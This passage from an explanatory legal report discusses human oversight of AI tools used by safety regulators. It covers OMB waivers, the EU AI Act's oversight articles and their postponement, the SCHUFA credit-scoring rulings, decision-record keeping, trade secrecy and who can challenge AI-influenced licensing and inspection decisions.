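A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The Department of Homeland Security's new AI policy lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the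 Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop for *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026).

The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so an applicant can't win in court simply by showing that an agency ignored it. But a challenger may learn from the published summaries that the agency used a certain tool, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

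M-25-21 still appears to be in force. A White House list from July 2026 contains no replacement, and this autumn Homeland Security's policy followed M-25-21 on sharing code. A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds contract terms for buying language models and gives staff a way to report outputs that breach its principles, but it does not replace the requirements for high-impact uses.

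### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

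Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Their obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July by amending the Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (those listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring systems). AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

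Most of the tools that safety regulators use do not seem to be on the Annex III list:

| Use | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Screening reports of side effects | No |
| Ranking companies for safety inspections | Generally not |
| Summarising or drafting a licence review | No |
| Assessing the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation | Yes, if the regulator has criminal enforcement powers |
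| Acting as a safety component in the electricity supply | Yes, but the operator would normally use this, not the regulator |

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses concentrates on decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan or a visa. The Act does not treat a tool that summarises drug trials as high-risk, although a mistaken drug approval could harm far more people than a mistaken loan refusal. European regulators that want Article 14's human oversight safeguards for such tools would have to adopt them voluntarily.

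However, they already have a general duty to give reasons. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the EU Court of Justice considered a customs decision about an electron microscope. The European Commission had always followed the advice of a group of experts because it had no other source of information. The court ruled that the group therefore needed the relevant technical knowledge, and found the decision invalid partly because its members lacked it. An agency that always followed a model could face a similar argument, because the model would have made the real assessment without anyone having shown that it was competent to do so.

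### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gives lenders a score that predicts how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman who had been denied a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the agency refused to disclose the details, citing trade secrecy.

EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If the lender's refusal had been the only decision that counted, the applicant would have had nobody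 to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The case is a legal example of practical displacement, since a human formally made the decision but the score determined the outcome. The ruling concerned personal data and credit, so it does not directly govern reactor licences or drug approvals. Regulators can still draw a useful question from it: would a different score have changed the result? Agreement rates can't show this, but good records of each decision might.

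The SCHUFA test and OMB's "principal basis" test both depend on how much weight the output carries in practice, but they differ in who can enforce them. An individual can take a SCHUFA-type complaint to a court or a data protection authority, whereas an American agency mostly decides for itself whether its AI is high-impact.

### What a decision record should hold

To show that an expert made the decision, an agency needs a record of what the AI contributed and what the expert did with it. Take the operator from the first section that asked to test its diesel generators less often:

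| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Generator-failure model 3.2, with its settings |
| Input | All maintenance entries from the past five years |
| Output | A score of 0.7, due mainly to one relay |
| Expert's own reasons | The plant replaced the relay last year, and the generators have started in every test since |
| Departure from the output | Reviewer gave the score no weight and recommended approval, provided the plant reports every failed start |

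The agency has to save the output itself because it may not be able to reproduce it later. Suppliers retire old models, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. For a summary, the agency should also record which documents the model received, so that a later reader can tell whether the model omitted a page or never received it.

The expert should write the reasons for a decision without asking the model for an explanation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model's explanation of its reasoning can be plausible whether or not it is true.

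US records law does not guarantee that agencies will keep all this. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an output counts as a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it to make a decision, shared it with others or saved it in its own systems. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the guidance to 21 August.

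The summary in the liver damage example would probably count as a record, because the reviewer relied on it. But agencies are allowed to destroy "intermediary" records, which are used to create a later record, once that later record exists. If the FDA classed the summary as intermediary, the agency could delete it after finishing the review, and nobody could then find out why the hepatitis page had disappeared. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

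The guidance allows agencies to keep more, and they should keep any output that informed a licence or an approval at least until the time for legal challenge has passed. Keeping these records may make reviewers less candid if outsiders could read their doubts. The CDC official's email about stopping data-mining results because of public records requests suggests this concern is real. US law often lets agencies withhold internal deliberations from the public, which encourages candour but also makes it harder for outsiders to find out when an expert did not deliberate.

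### Trade secrets and gaming

An agency may have the records and still be unable or unwilling to release them. Suppliers want to protect their models, and companies could game a risk score if they knew exactly how it worked. Reed and colleagues point out that commercial confidentiality can also keep information about a model's risks from the organisation using it. This is a problem well before anyone sues, because the agency can't explain what it doesn't know. When it buys the model, it should secure the right to see the test data and known faults.

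Courts have not treated trade secrecy as enough to defeat a challenge to an automated decision. In 2017 a federal judge allowed Houston teachers to go to trial over job evaluations based on a company's secret algorithm, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit-check company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation. Both cases concerned decisions about individuals, and neither involved a safety regulator.

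A regulator could use the same approach by giving different people different amounts of information:

- The public would learn what the tool does, what kinds of data it uses and how often it was wrong in tests.
- An applicant would also get the input and output for its own case, and the expert's reasons.
- A court or an independent expert bound to confidentiality could examine the model itself.

This would protect most trade secrets, because an applicant rarely needs the model's code to show that a score is wrong. Gaming is a greater concern for inspections than for licences. An inspectorate could keep the current weights secret and publish its error rates and past scores. A licence applicant, however, needs to know why it was refused so that it can fix the problem. Disclosing the reasons is useful if the applicant can improve its score only by making the plant safer.

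### Who can challenge an output

Suppose the reviewer had refused the generator request because of the 0.7 score. The operator could see from the decision record that the score depended on the old relay, submit proof of the replacement and ask the agency to run the model again. If the new score was 0.3 and the reviewer had given no other reason, the refusal would be hard to defend. The operator could also argue that the agency had never tested the model on generators of that design. Both arguments concern the evidence for this decision, so they are more likely to succeed than a general complaint about AI.

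People who live near the plant have a harder task. Under the NRC's long-standing hearing rules, anyone contesting the safety of a licence must show a genuine dispute with the application, and complaining that staff reviewed it badly is not enough. If the operator's application relied on an AI forecast of how a component will age, residents could challenge the forecast, but they would probably need an expert to do so. If NRC staff relied on a faulty AI summary, residents would have to find the flaw in the application that the summary concealed.

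Taking part informally does not secure a right to sue either. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Texas could not challenge a licence to store spent nuclear fuel in the state, because it had commented on the proposal without becoming a party to the NRC's proceeding. Residents therefore need to seek a hearing early, often before they can tell whether the staff's review was sound. This makes courts more likely to correct an AI error that leads to a wrongful refusal than one that leads to a dangerous approval.

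An employer can refuse entry to OSHA inspectors who have no warrant. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the agency can get a warrant by showing that it chose the workplace under a general plan based on neutral criteria. If it used a machine-learned score to choose the workplace, it might have to explain to a judge why the score meets that test.

Workers have almost no way to challenge a low score that keeps inspectors away. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Agencies also don't normally announce which sites they have decided to skip. Workers can still report a hazard, and random inspections might find one that nobody has reported.
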